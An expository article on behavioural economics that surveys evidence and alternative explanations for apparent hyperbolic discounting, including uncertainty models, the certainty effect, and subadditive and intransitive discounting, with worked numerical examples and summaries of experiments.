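# Alternative explanations of apparent hyperbolic discounting: uncertainty, subadditivity and similarity

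## Hyperbolic discounting and the preference reversals to be explained

Hyperbolic discounting is a model of how people value future rewards. In this model, a delay reduces the value of a reward steeply at first and more gradually afterwards, so a month's wait reduces its value much more if it starts today than if it starts in a year. Economists and psychologists have used the model to explain why people make patient plans and then drop them when temptation is immediate, as when they abandon diets, oversleep or fail to give up heroin. Many read this pattern as a sign of irrational impatience. Other researchers accept that people make such choices but doubt the explanation. Some think people distrust delayed rewards because something may go wrong in the meantime. Others have found that people discount a stretch of time more heavily when they take it in parts, or have argued that people do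 not discount at all and instead compare options by how similar they look.

The choices are usually between a smaller, sooner sum of money (SS) and a larger, later one (LL). In *Immediacy and Certainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Keren and Roelofsma (1995) offered people 100 guilders immediately or 110 guilders in four weeks, and 82% preferred the 100. When both sums were delayed by a further 26 weeks, so that waiting four more weeks still earned ten more guilders, only 37% preferred the 100.

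### Three ways to discount

The standard economic model, which Paul Samuelson set out in a 1937 article, does not allow for this change. A person in the model multiplies the value of each future reward by a discount function, D(t), which is the share of value that remains after a delay of t. The discount rate is the percentage by which a reward would have to grow to make up for one more unit of delay. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, object that a single rate combines different motives. They use "time preference" for wanting satisfaction now rather than later, and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later reward, including doubt that it will come. Someone who picks SS therefore shows time discounting but may have no time preference.

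Samuelson's discounting is exponential. Value falls by the same proportion for each unit of delay:

D(t) = 1/(1 + r)^t

Suppose r is 3% a week. Then 110 guilders in four weeks are worth 110/1.03^4 = 97.73 guilders today, so an exponential discounter chooses SS. With SS at 26 weeks and LL at 30, the two are worth 46.37 and 45.32 guilders today, and the discounter chooses SS again. The delay that the two sums share cancels out, so the value of LL divided by the value of SS is always 1.1/1.03^4. An exponential discounter, however impatient, is therefore equally impatient about the near pair and the distant one.

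Hyperbolic discounting, in the form most familiar to psychologists, replaces the power with a simple product:

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The discount rate after a delay of t is now k/(1 + kt), which shrinks as t grows. With k at 0.04 a week, the rate is 4% for the first week and just under 2% for the week that begins 26 weeks from now. In the near choice, SS is worth 100 guilders and LL is worth 110/1.16 = 94.83, so SS is preferred. In the distant choice, SS is worth 100/2.04 = 49.02 and LL is worth 110/2.2 = 50, so LL is preferred. The two options have the same value, 62.50 guilders, when SS is 15 weeks away.

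Economists more often use the quasi-hyperbolic function, which David Laibson popularised in the 1990s:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδ^t for any later t

Here β is an extra discount applied once to everything that is not immediate, and δ is the share of value that remains after each unit of delay. If β is 0.9 and δ is 0.995 a week, LL in four weeks is worth 97.03 guilders, less than the 100 guilders available now, so SS is preferred. If both are put off by 26 weeks, β applies to both, and LL is preferred because it is worth 85.18 and SS only 79.00. Adding the same delay to both rewards can reverse the preference only if SS was immediate, which is why researchers call β the measure of present bias. When β is 1, there is no present bias and the function is exponential.

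Both alternatives yield declining impatience: people discount an interval of fixed length less the later it begins. Keren and Roelofsma tested this properly by holding the interval at four weeks, whereas much of the other evidence for declining rates confuses the delay before an interval with its length. Not every careful study finds the pattern. In *Discounting Behavior*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014) gave a representative sample of 413 Danish adults choices involving real money, and allowed for the possibility that people value a second hundred crowns less than the first. Assuming exponential discounting, they estimated an average rate of 9% a year. They found no support for the quasi-hyperbolic function, and only small departures from a constant rate under the other functions.

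### Two kinds of reversal

Keren and Roelofsma found a cross-sectional reversal, in which people at one moment prefer SS in the near pair and LL in the distant pair. In a longitudinal reversal, a person chooses between the same two dated rewards twice, and chooses differently once the dates are close. The novelist William Burroughs backslid in this way when he planned to taper off heroin and ran out of it four days later. The hyperbolic discounter in the last example will show both reversals. She picks the 110 guilders half a year ahead, but switches to the 100 once it is less than 15 weeks away.

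The first reversal does not imply the second, although much of the literature has inferred one from the other. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) explain why in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, using the example of a boy whose girlfriend's birthday is in three weeks. He prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks because he needs the money for a present. He also prefers $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26 weeks, since both dates fall after the birthday. These preferences form a cross-sectional reversal, but after 26 weeks he has no reason to want the $100 early, so he sticks to his choice. Uncertainty about delayed rewards can likewise produce the first reversal without the second.

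Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, works out exactly what is missing from the inference. He separates three conditions:

- Stationarity: on any given day, a person's ranking of two dated payments depends on the amounts and the gap between the dates, and not on how far off the pair is.
- Time invariance: the person ranks payments in the same way on every day, provided that each payment is as far from that day as before.
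- Time consistency: the person ranks the same two dated payments alike on whatever day one asks.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose someone today prefers $110 in five weeks to $100 in four. If her preferences are stationary, she also prefers $110 in one week to $100 now. If they are also time invariant, she will still have that second preference in four weeks, when the original payments will be one week away and immediate. She will therefore stick with her original choice, which makes her time consistent. A cross-sectional reversal violates stationarity, but it implies a longitudinal reversal only if the person is time invariant. The boy is not time invariant, because his preference depends on a birthday, which is a fixed calendar date.

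Halevy then measured all three in the same people. First-year economics students at the University of British Columbia went down a list, choosing on each line between $100 and a sum of $99 to $110 a week later. The line at which a student switched to the later payment shows how much money the student required to wait a week. Halevy measured this for a week starting immediately, for a week starting four weeks later, and again for that later week once the four weeks had passed.

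Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 56 were time consistent, but 15 of those 56 had violated stationarity. An experimenter who saw only their first-day choices and reasoned in the usual way would have wrongly predicted that they would change their minds. Another 25 students had stationary preferences on the first day but later changed their minds. The textbook hyperbolic discounter is more impatient about the near week than the distant one, has the same attitude whatever the starting date, and therefore reverses preferences. Three students fitted this description, as did five of the 59 in a second version with a different payment system.

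Part of the remaining inconsistency seems to come from a shortage of cash. In the main experiment, 37 students became more impatient as the payment drew near. Eighteen of them were among the 25 students who had taken an immediate $100 on every line of at least one list. Someone who is short of cash this week but was not last month would choose this way. Halevy's stakes were modest and his delays short, so the exact proportions may not hold for larger stakes or longer delays, but the logical point does not depend on them.

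### Asking the same people twice

Longitudinal tests are much rarer than cross-sectional ones. Their natural measure is the share of all switches that go from the larger, later reward (LL) to the smaller, sooner one (SS). This share should be about half if people change their minds at random or for reasons unrelated to delay, and more than half if they discount hyperbolically.

Ainslie and Haendel ran the earliest of these tests in 1983 with 23 patients in a programme for substance abuse. On a Monday the patients chose between a sum paid that Friday and a sum 25% larger paid the following Monday, and on the Friday they could choose again. Of 30 switches, 26 were to the smaller sum. But the first choice was not binding, and patients who took part in several rounds, or watched others do so, would have noticed. They may have chosen the larger sum when first asked because it seemed the more responsible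 answer and they could still switch on Friday.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998) found an even more lopsided result with snacks. Their participants chose between junk food (chocolate or beer nuts) and fruit, first a week ahead and then at the time of eating, and 70 of 75 switches were towards junk food. Treating fruit as the larger, later reward assumes that chocolate gives immediate pleasure and fruit gives later health benefits, but the experiment measured neither. Read and colleagues compare this to a diner who repeatedly books a Thai restaurant but then eats at a Greek one. Nobody would attribute that to hyperbolic discounting without evidence that Greek food gives pleasure earlier.

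In 2009 Sayman and Öncüler found switching in the opposite direction when they gave successive classes of MBA students at the business school INSEAD a choice between sums of money very like Ainslie and Haendel's. Only 29 of 95 switches were towards the smaller, sooner reward (SS), so most of the students who switched had become more patient as the money came closer. Read and colleagues suspect that participants influenced one another in both studies. Recovering addicts with a weekend ahead may have talked one another into taking the cash, and students on a negotiation course into taking the better return. That is a guess, though a sensible one, and it led Read and colleagues to test people alone.

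In the first of their two experiments, 128 people answered by email on four consecutive Tuesdays. They chose between sums such as £20 within a day and £21 in a week, and faced the later pairs again as the payment dates approached. Each week the experimenters paid one participant in fifteen according to one of their choices. Between the earliest and last choices for each pair, participants switched 86 times, 44 of them towards SS. The same people did show the cross-sectional pattern in the first week, when 47% chose SS if it was immediate and 38% or 39% if it was not. The usual one-day experiment would therefore have made this group look hyperbolic, but they did not behave that way over the following weeks.

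Payment within a day may not count as immediate, so for the second experiment Read and colleagues took turns sleeping in order to email a gift certificate within the hour. They asked 201 Americans to choose between $20 in three weeks and $21 in five weeks, then surprised them after three weeks by letting them choose again. Of the 39 switches, 19 were towards the smaller, sooner reward. Pooling the two experiments, Read and colleagues estimate that the true share of impatient switches lies between 43% and 58%. This range allows for a slight tilt towards impatience, but one much smaller than in the earlier results.

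Many of those who switched to SS in the second experiment wrote that they did so because something had come up. One had given notice at work and felt short of money, and another had remembered her husband's birthday. People can picture a need more easily once it has arisen, so news of this kind can lead them to favour the present without changing how they weigh time.

For food and drugs, the authors prefer George Loewenstein's theory of visceral arousal. The smell of frying bacon makes people want bacon. People who can smell bacon can usually also eat it soon, so it is easy to mistake the effect of the smell for an effect of the short delay. The snack data only partly fit this theory. Of the 50 people who were hungry at both choices, 37 picked junk food both times, as the theory would suggest. But among the 50 who had eaten before both choices, 23 of 24 switches were still towards junk food.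 A change in hunger cannot explain those switches, although the sight of the chocolate might.

Defenders of hyperbolic discounting have given two main answers to the null result. One is that participants remembered their earlier answers and wanted to look consistent. Read and colleagues reply that many participants were inconsistent, but equally often in both directions. They add that nobody had previously thought memory a cure for weakness of will. The other answer is that people tend to calculate when choosing between sums of money, and have learned to override their natural impatience when they do. Read and colleagues see no reason to treat the impatient self as the real one and the patient self as a product of schooling. Their reply is fair, but it does not answer a weaker version of the defenders' point, that choices about small sums of money may be a poor guide to choices about things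 people enjoy or dread.

### Work, food and money

Preference reversals also appear in experiments with unpleasant work. For *Working Over Time* (2013), a working paper that became a journal article in 2015, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks of dull tasks, transcribing blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris. In the first week participants divided tasks between the second week and the third. In the second week they divided them again, knowing that chance would decide which division counted. Everybody who finished got the same $100 at the end, however they had divided the tasks. In advance, people assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date. When that date came they assigned 24.1, a cut of 9.3%. *Working Over Time* estimates β at 0.89 for effort, and at between 0.97 and 0.99 for cash in a parallel experiment with the same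 people.

Halevy objects that people made the advance decision in the laboratory and the later one online, so more than the date changed. But the finding held up in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), an experiment run entirely online over three days. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future one, which gives a β for effort of 0.70 to 0.79, while β for money did not differ reliably from 1.

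The wider literature shows a similar gap, but its size is in dispute. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies. After correcting for the selective publication of striking results, they estimate β at 0.94 for money. For other rewards they get 0.75, with effort somewhere between money and things that people consume. *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University in Prague, is a larger synthesis that draws on 1,050 estimates from 130 studies. Its uncorrected average is 0.92, and correcting for selective reporting raises this to between 0.95 and 0.99. The thesis finds selective reporting mainly in field studies and studies of real effort, whereas Cheung and colleagues see no sign of it among non-monetary rewards. If the thesis is right, selective reporting explains some of the gap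 between effort and money.

There are good reasons to expect people to treat money differently from food or work. Money does not have to be spent on the day it arrives. A person with savings or a credit card can take the larger, later sum and still buy dinner tonight, so the choice may show little beyond the interest rate that the person faces elsewhere. Saving and borrowing can't shift the unpleasantness of an hour of transcription, which falls on the day the person does it. On this reasoning, people with no savings and no credit should treat money more as others treat food or work. Cheung, Tymula and Wang reported a broadly similar pattern in 2022, from a longitudinal experiment with 697 low-income Chinese high-school students. When the students decided on the earlier date rather than in advance, they took 7% more money and 4.2% more food on that date.

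Even a clean longitudinal reversal can have the innocent explanation that Read and colleagues' participants gave: a person may put off Tuesday's tasks because Tuesday turned out to be busy. According to Cerrone and colleagues, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) have shown that several assumptions about what people learn between the two decisions can explain the same pair of choices if the experimenter knows only which option they ranked higher. The Berkeley experiment provides some evidence against this explanation. When offered the chance, 59% of participants chose to make their advance decisions more likely to count, and they were largely the ones who had shown present bias. People who expected to learn something useful by Tuesday would have wanted to remain able to change their decisions. However, participants took the offer only when it cost them nothing.

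## Uncertainty about whether and when a reward will arrive

A person who takes 100 guilders now over 110 in four weeks may doubt that the 110 will come. Few people would call that a mistake. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021), points out that even Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, who saw no reason to care less about a pleasure merely because it is later, allowed for uncertainty. Doubt easily explains why people discount at all, but it is less obvious why it should make them discount a distant month less than the coming one.

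### An unknown risk of loss

Suppose first that the person knows the risk. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per week that a reward still on offer will disappear. If λ is constant, the reward survives for t weeks with probability e^(−λt). Someone who values a reward at its size times its chance of arriving therefore discounts it by e^(−λt). This discounting is exponential, so a known and constant risk cannot explain either kind of reversal.

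Peter Sozou, an evolutionary theorist, changed one assumption in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998). In his model the hazard rate is still constant, but the person does not know what it is. She thinks low rates likelier than high ones, and her beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k:

f(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k)

To find the chance that the reward survives for t weeks, she averages the survival curves for all the possible rates, giving each the weight she thinks it deserves. With the integral running from zero to infinity, the average is

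∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

which is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. Azfar published a similar argument in 1999. The reason for the result is that survival is evidence about the risk. As *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), a blog post on Sozou's model, explains, a deal that is still alive after 80 months is probably a safe one, and so will probably still be alive after 100.

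The size of this effect follows from the same beliefs. If the reward has survived to week s, the person multiplies her original weight on each rate by e^(−λs), the probability of surviving that long at that rate, and rescales. Her new beliefs are again exponential, with mean

k/(1 + ks)

Suppose k is 0.05 a week. In the near choice, she compares 100 guilders with 110/1.2 = 91.7 and takes the 100. When the sums are due in 26 and 30 weeks, she compares 100/2.3 = 43.5 with 110/2.5 = 44.0 and prefers to wait, so she shows the cross-sectional reversal. If both offers are still good after 26 weeks, her estimate of the hazard has fallen from 5% a week to 2.2%. The 110 guilders, now four weeks away, are worth 101.2 to her, more than the 100 she could take immediately, so she sticks to her plan.

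Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), object that Sozou's model predicts that preferences change over time in the wrong direction. In an example they take from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, most people in February would rather do a seven-hour tax return on 1 April than an eight-hour one on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches they want to put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that in Sozou's model, each week the chore does not go away is a sign that the hazard is low, so people should become more determined to do it on 1 April. Read and colleagues disagree, holding that the passage of time does not change the choice in this model.

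Each claim is right about a different kind of risk. If a single event, such as the experimenter going bankrupt, would cancel both rewards, then reaching week 26 without that event raises the chances of both in the same proportion, so their ranking cannot change. Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, proves this for any steadily falling survival curve, provided that people maximise expected utility (the average of how much they value each outcome, weighted by its probability). A hazard that declines over calendar time therefore cannot produce a longitudinal reversal either.

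Suppose that each reward faces its own hazard, as two cheques from different banks would, and that the person knows only that the two hazards have the same rate. Two cheques that have both survived for 26 weeks provide twice as much evidence about that rate as one would. Her estimate of it falls to k/(1 + 2ks), or 1.4% a week, and the 110 guilders are worth 104.2. Had the later sum been 108 guilders, she would have planned to take the 100, which was worth 43.5 to her against 43.2 for the 108. She would now switch to the 108, which is worth 102.3. Separate hazards thus produce the growing patience that Dasgupta and Maskin describe. Their own illustration does not fit, because the event they mention, Congress repealing the tax laws, would cancel the chore on either date.

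Sozou's model therefore makes the cross-sectional reversal rational, given reasonable doubts, but it doesn't explain backsliding. Some evidence suggests that people have the doubts it requires. In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007) asked 31 students in Tokyo to choose between immediate and delayed sums of imaginary money, and to estimate the chance that each delayed sum would arrive. A hyperbola fitted these estimates better than an exponential curve, and students whose estimates fell faster with delay tended to discount more.

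But the students discounted delayed money less than their own estimates of the risk would imply. They put the chance of receiving money due in a year at about 60%, yet the typical student valued it at more than 80% of its face value. Risk-loving cannot explain the gap, because the students valued risky money at close to its average payout when the experimenters stated the odds. The students also gave their estimates after making their choices, so some may not have thought about the risk until then.

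### A reward that may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin keep the uncertainty but apply it to when a reward will arrive. They imagine a blackbird waiting beside a raspberry bush. The raspberries are worth V and will most likely ripen at time T, but at any moment before then they may ripen early, with probability q per unit of time. A flock of crows may strip the bush first, at a known and constant hazard rate r. With the integral running from 0 to T, the raspberries are worth

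V × [∫ qe^(−rt) dt + (1 − qT)e^(−rT)]

The integral covers early ripening, and the other term covers ripening on the expected date, which has probability 1 − qT. A blackberry bush some way off has a larger payoff, V′, and a later date, T′, but the same q and r. The bird can watch only one bush at a time.

Let r be 0.05 and q be 0.04. The raspberries are worth 1 and due at time 10, and the blackberries are worth 1.25 and due at time 20. At time 0 the expected values are 0.68 for the raspberries and 0.72 for the blackberries, so the bird waits for the blackberries. It does so mainly because they have an 80% chance of ripening early. If neither crop has ripened by time t, the probability of ripening at each moment becomes

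q/(1 − qt)

This figure rises with t, but the overall chance of early ripening falls as the time left for it shrinks. By time 8 the raspberries are at most two units of time away and are worth 0.91, while the blackberries may still be twelve units away and are worth 0.87. The bird will have switched to the raspberries shortly after time 5.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove that such a switch can happen only once and only in the impatient direction. Let W be the current expected value of a crop and Q the updated density q/(1 − qt). While the crop remains unripe, W changes at the rate

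rW + Q(W − V)

The first term is a gain, because the crop has come nearer without the crows getting it. The second is a loss, because another moment has passed in which the bird might have had the full V. Whenever the two crops have the same W, their rates of change differ only through V, and the crop with the larger V loses value relative to the other. The blackberries can therefore fall behind the raspberries but can never overtake them again.

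This is a longitudinal reversal, and it is rational. At time 0, the bird could foresee the switch and would benefit from it, so it would refuse any offer to commit itself to the blackberries.

The result also holds when the two rewards may have different chances of coming early and may come late, under two conditions. At each moment, the sooner reward must be at least as likely to arrive as the later one, but not so much more likely that this outweighs its smaller size. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because if only the raspberries could ripen early during a given week, a week without ripe fruit would count against them alone, and the bird would become more patient.

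### Evolved urges and the pigeons that blocked them

Dasgupta and Maskin suppose that evolution has given animals and people urges that lead to the right choice in the average situation, without calculation. An animal can usually see how big a reward is and roughly when it is due, but not how likely it is to come early. So it feels the urge to switch even when the dates are fixed. The passage of time then gives no reason to switch, so an animal that planned to wait and gives in has made a mistake. If the situation keeps recurring, the animal may learn to block the urge.

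Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green showed in 1972 that pigeons can commit themselves in advance to a larger, later reward. One key led, after a pause, to a choice between a little food at once and more food later. The other led, after the same pause, only to the larger, later meal. When the pause was short, the pigeons picked the key that offered the choice and then took the small meal, but when it was long, they picked the key that led only to the large one.

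Dasgupta and Maskin give a simplified summary of this research, including later work by George Ainslie. A pigeon chooses between a small meal and a large one and can change its choice later, unless it pecks a third key at the start to prevent this. More pigeons switched from the large meal to the small one than the other way. Few used the third key in early rounds. Most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched, and many such birds ended up committing themselves to the large meal.

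All this fits an explanation based on misfiring urges and gradual learning. The slow start is only weak evidence for it, though, because a pigeon needs practice to learn what a key does, whatever its discount function.

The simple version of the model, where rewards may come early but never late, also has a problem. Giving in is a mistake only if the larger reward is worth waiting for when the dates are fixed. In the blackbird example it is not, because with fixed dates the raspberries would be worth 0.61 at time 0 and the blackberries only 0.46. The bird's error would then be its early patience, which the switch would correct.

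Changing the numbers does not help. Suppose the larger reward is worth waiting for under fixed dates. Just before the smaller reward is due, it is worth V, and the larger one is worth at least as much as it would be with a fixed date, since any surprise can only bring it forward. The larger reward is therefore still ahead then. A larger reward that falls behind never catches up, so it must have been ahead all along, and the animal never has an urge to block.

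The model therefore reproduces the pigeons' behaviour only if rewards can arrive late, as the general version allows. Suppose the small reward is 1 at time 10 and the large one is 1.7 at time 20, with r still at 0.05 but q at only 0.01. If the large reward does not come early, it arrives on time in 60% of cases and six units late in the rest. The large reward is then worth more than the small one at time 0 (0.66 against 0.62) but less just before time 10 (0.97 against 1). With a fixed date, it would be worth 1.03 just before time 10, so an animal that followed its urge to take the small reward would lose by it.

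The theory therefore requires that animals evolved among large rewards that often came late. This is plausible, but Dasgupta and Maskin offer no evidence for it, and they say a proper test would have to examine the choices each species typically faces. The urges would also have to be weak for money, because otherwise Read and colleagues would have seen more switches to the smaller sum.

People sometimes face delays of unknown length, as children did in the marshmallow experiments, a famous test of self-control. The children could have a bigger treat if they waited for the experimenter to come back, but nobody told them when that would be. According to Callender, McGuire and Kable argued in 2013 that under this uncertainty it is often rational for a child to stop waiting and take the smaller treat.

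### The pull of certainty

Sozou's model and Dasgupta and Maskin's model both assume that people value a reward in proportion to its probability. Halving the chances of both rewards should therefore halve both values and leave the choice unchanged. Keren and Roelofsma tested this in another part of their experiment, which Reddinger (2025) describes in *Temptation*. When each sum had a 50% chance of being paid, 39% of participants chose the immediate one, less than half the share that chose it when payment was certain. For the distant pair, the share choosing the earlier sum hardly changed, at 33%. Most of the extra impatience about the near pair disappeared once the immediate money was no longer certain, which neither model can explain.

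The most likely explanation is the certainty effect, a well-known pattern in choices between gambles. A person may be indifferent between a certain 3 and an 80% chance of 4, yet prefer a 40% chance of 4 to a 50% chance of 3. The second choice differs from the first only in that both probabilities are halved, so someone who maximised expected utility would be indifferent there too.

Suppose delay carries risk, and a reward has a 20% chance of being lost each day. A choice between 3 now and 4 tomorrow is then a choice between a certain 3 and an 80% chance of 4. If the choice is between 3 in three days and 4 in four days, the chances of receiving them are about 51% and 41%. Only an immediate reward is certain, so people who give extra weight to certainty will look as though they give extra weight to the present.

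Halevy developed this argument formally in 2008. In 2011 Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin reported a strong correlation between how far people distort probabilities and how fast their discount rates decline, though Saito notes that a few experiments have found no such link. Saito also proves that, if time is continuous and every delay carries some risk, people show the certainty effect if and only if they discount quasi-hyperbolically. Unlike Sozou's model, this one produces real backsliding, because the smaller reward becomes certain when its date arrives, while the larger one remains only probable.

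Reddinger tested the idea with real work. He recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and 180 completed the study. On a Monday, they divided 360 tasks, which involved counting the zeros in strings of digits, between that Wednesday and the next. On the first Wednesday, they divided the tasks again. In the baseline group, each person made ten decisions, one of which was randomly chosen to take effect. Reddinger estimates β for this group at 0.895, close to the estimate from the Berkeley experiment, which used a similar method. In another group, people who chose on the first Wednesday knew their choice was certain to take effect. Their estimated β is 0.281, so they gave work due that day more than three times the weight of later work.

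If that is right, experiments that pick one decision at random have missed most of people's present bias. The exact figure is unreliable, because its standard error is 0.19 and it is based on only two choices per person. The results also don't set certainty apart as clearly as the theory requires. When the Wednesday choice had an even chance of counting, β was 0.336, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.281 found when it was certain to count. When the chance was one in five, β was 0.775. The bias may simply grow as a choice becomes more likely to count. That would be hard to reconcile with Keren and Roelofsma's result, in which an even chance removed most of the effect, although their money was imaginary.

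The certainty accounts do not make the behaviour rational by the usual standard of expected utility. They attribute impatience to a way of treating risk that most economists already regard as a mistake. A person who treats risk this way will make plans and then abandon them when the time comes, without having learned anything else new.

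## Subadditive discounting: the effect of dividing an interval

Uncertainty models try to explain why people discount a distant month less than a near one. Read (2001), in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, doubted that people generally do. In many experiments, people say how much money in six months, and how much in twelve, would be worth as much to them as $100 now. They usually want a lower yearly return for the twelve-month wait, and researchers infer that they discount the second six months less than the first. But the twelve-month wait is also twice as long, and people would give the same answers if they discounted long intervals at a lower rate than short ones, whenever those intervals began.

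This confound affects some influential evidence, including a 1989 study by Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil in which the sooner sum was always immediate. Read and Scholten (2006), in *Beyond Discounting*, point out that each longer delay in that study was therefore also a longer interval, and they call the resulting decline in the discount rate a "pseudo-delay effect". To separate the effect of delay from that of interval length, an experimenter has to ask about the second six months directly.

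### The parts and the whole

The discount fraction of an interval is the share of a reward's value that is left after discounting over it. If value depends only on how far away a reward is, the fraction for the interval from date a to date c is D(c)/D(a). Dividing the interval at some date b makes no difference, because D(b) cancels out:

[D(b)/D(a)] × [D(c)/D(b)] = D(c)/D(a)

In exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the fraction of a reward's value kept over a whole interval is the product of the fractions kept over its parts. For example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 per year keeps 0.80 of the value after one year and 0.67 after two. The second year alone therefore keeps 0.83 of what remained after the first, and 0.80 × 0.83 is 0.67. Sozou's survival probabilities multiply in the same way, so his model does not predict more discounting when a wait is divided.

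Discounting is subadditive if the fractions for the parts multiply to less than the fraction for the whole. Read proposed a formula in which the discount fraction depends on the length of the interval, L, and not on when it starts:

F = exp(−d·L^s)

Here d measures how heavily the person discounts, and s, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much lengthening the interval adds to the discounting. When s is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting.

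Suppose d is 0.3 and s is 0.5, with L in years. A one-year wait leaves 0.74 of the value. A two-year wait leaves 0.65 if it is treated as one interval, but 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.55 if it is divided into two single years. An experimenter who offers only waits that start today will find an annual discount rate of 35% for the one-year wait and 24% for the two-year wait, and will infer that the person discounts the second year at 13%, although the same person would require 35% if asked about the second year by itself.

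Read found strong subadditive discounting and no evidence of declining impatience in three experiments where people chose between options. Read and Roelofsma (2003), in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, repeated the test with matching, a method in which people name the sum that makes two options equally attractive. They again found strong subadditivity, along with weak evidence of declining impatience, which they suggest subadditivity alone might also explain.

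Two choices show the effect without any estimate of discount rates. In 2010 Scholten and Read, in *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, reported that 60% of 196 people preferred $100 in 19 months to $118 in 22 months. Only 38% of them preferred $100 in 16 months to $136 in 22 months, although both choices offered $18 for every three months of waiting. An exponential or hyperbolic discounter who takes the $100 in the first choice should also take it in the second. If an extra $18 is too little for waiting from month 19 to month 22, it is also too little for waiting from month 16 to month 19. Going from $118 to $136 over the next three months is no more attractive, because it is a smaller proportional gain.

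### Two representative samples

Much of the early evidence came from students choosing between imaginary sums. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2012), in *Interpreting Time Horizon Effects in Inter-Temporal Choice*, used real money and two representative samples of German adults, of 500 and 1,503 people. Interviewers visited people at home and offered them a choice between an early payment and a later one, raising the later payment step by step. People in the smaller sample had a one-in-seven chance of being paid according to one of their choices, and those in the larger sample had a one-in-nine chance.

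Everyone in the smaller sample weighed €100 against a later payment over three intervals: now to six months, now to twelve months, and six to twelve months. Earlier researchers had usually compared only two such intervals, and the conclusion depends heavily on which two.

| Design | Waits compared, in months | Prediction if impatience declines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 0–6 and 0–12 | More impatient over 0–6 | More impatient over 0–6 |
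| Shifted | 0–6 and 6–12 | More impatient over 0–6 | About equally impatient |
| Overlapping and shifted | 0–12 and 6–12 | More impatient over 0–12 | More impatient over 6–12 |

People required a median of €119 for the first six months, €120 for the second six and €129 for the full twelve. Compounding the two half-years gives €143, so people wanted about €14 more when the year was divided in two. In the larger sample, people who considered a one-month wait were about as impatient when it began in a year as when it began immediately.

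Under the overlapping design alone, roughly 70% of the smaller sample would appear to have declining impatience. Under the overlapping and shifted design, 70% of the same people would seem to become more impatient with delay. Dohmen and colleagues could classify 344 people using all three waits together. About 12% fitted declining impatience, 11% a constant rate and 11% a rising one. Nearly half were more impatient over each half-year than over the whole year. Even with a generous allowance for careless answers, 46% fitted no discount function.

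Dohmen and colleagues considered some less radical explanations. People may value each extra euro less than the one before, which would make the larger payments for long waits less attractive than their size suggests. But the standard measure of this tendency would have to be 35 to explain the results, and studies of lotteries put it between 0.55 and 0.75. People may also overlook compound interest and so overestimate the return on a twelve-month wait, but this would account for only about two percentage points of a ten-point gap in yearly rates.

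The study says little about present bias. All the payments went by post, so even the earliest could take two days to arrive.

### Choices that go in a circle

These answers imply intransitive choice, in which someone prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. Take a person who gives the median answers. To her, €100 now is as good as €119 in six months, which at her rate for the second half-year is as good as €143 in twelve months. She should therefore refuse €129 in twelve months instead of €100 now, but she says it would be enough. This reasoning assumes that she wants the same percentage return on €119 as on €100, and that she has no special need for money on any of the dates.

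Roelofsma and Read published an experiment in 2000 that does not depend on these assumptions. *Discounting by Intervals* (Scholten and Read, 2006) describes it. The options were 7 guilders in one week, 8 in two weeks, 9 in four weeks and 10 in seven weeks. Some people's choices were circular. Most often, these people preferred 7 guilders to 8, 8 to 9 and 9 to 10, but preferred 10 to 7. A discount function that depends only on delay cannot produce this pattern, whatever its shape, because it gives each option a single value and those values can be ranked.

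Read's formula can produce this cycle of preferences because the value of a later sum depends on which earlier sum it is compared with. Let d be 0.14 and s be 0.5, with L in weeks. If the person chooses between 7 guilders and 8 guilders a week later, the 8 are worth 6.96 to her, so she takes the 7. She also takes 8 guilders over 9 two weeks later, which are worth 7.38, and 9 guilders over 10 three weeks later, which are worth 7.85. But over the whole six weeks, 10 guilders are worth 7.10, so she prefers them to the 7.

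Such a person is inconsistent in a way that could cost her money. If she held the promise of 10 guilders, she would pay a cent to swap it for the 9, another to swap that for the 8, and another for the 7. She would then pay a fourth cent to get the 10 back.

None of this involves present bias, since every option is at least a week away. Under Read's formula, she also never reverses her choice between the same two rewards as time passes, because the gap between their dates stays the same. This agrees with the longitudinal experiments of Read and colleagues, in which people switched about equally often in each direction. However, the formula cannot explain the cross-sectional reversal that Keren and Roelofsma found, because they also kept the gap constant, at four weeks.

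A subadditive discounter may still abandon a long wait partway through. With d at 0.3 and s at 0.5, she will give up $100 now for $160 in two years, which is worth $105 to her. If someone offers her $130 a year later, the new offer divides the wait in two, and she will take it because the $160 is now worth only $119 to her. Her preference between the $130 and the $160 is the same as it would have been at the start.

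### Very short intervals and immediate rewards

Dividing very short intervals can have the opposite effect. Scholten and Read asked London students to choose between imaginary sums to find the later sum that each student thought as good as an earlier £500. They analysed the answers of 42 students after excluding 11 whose answers were extreme or inconsistent. For three successive one-week waits, the average sums were £542, £530 and £532, which compound to £611. For a single three-week wait, the students wanted £679. Discounting was therefore superadditive, meaning that the students discounted more over the undivided interval than over its three parts combined.

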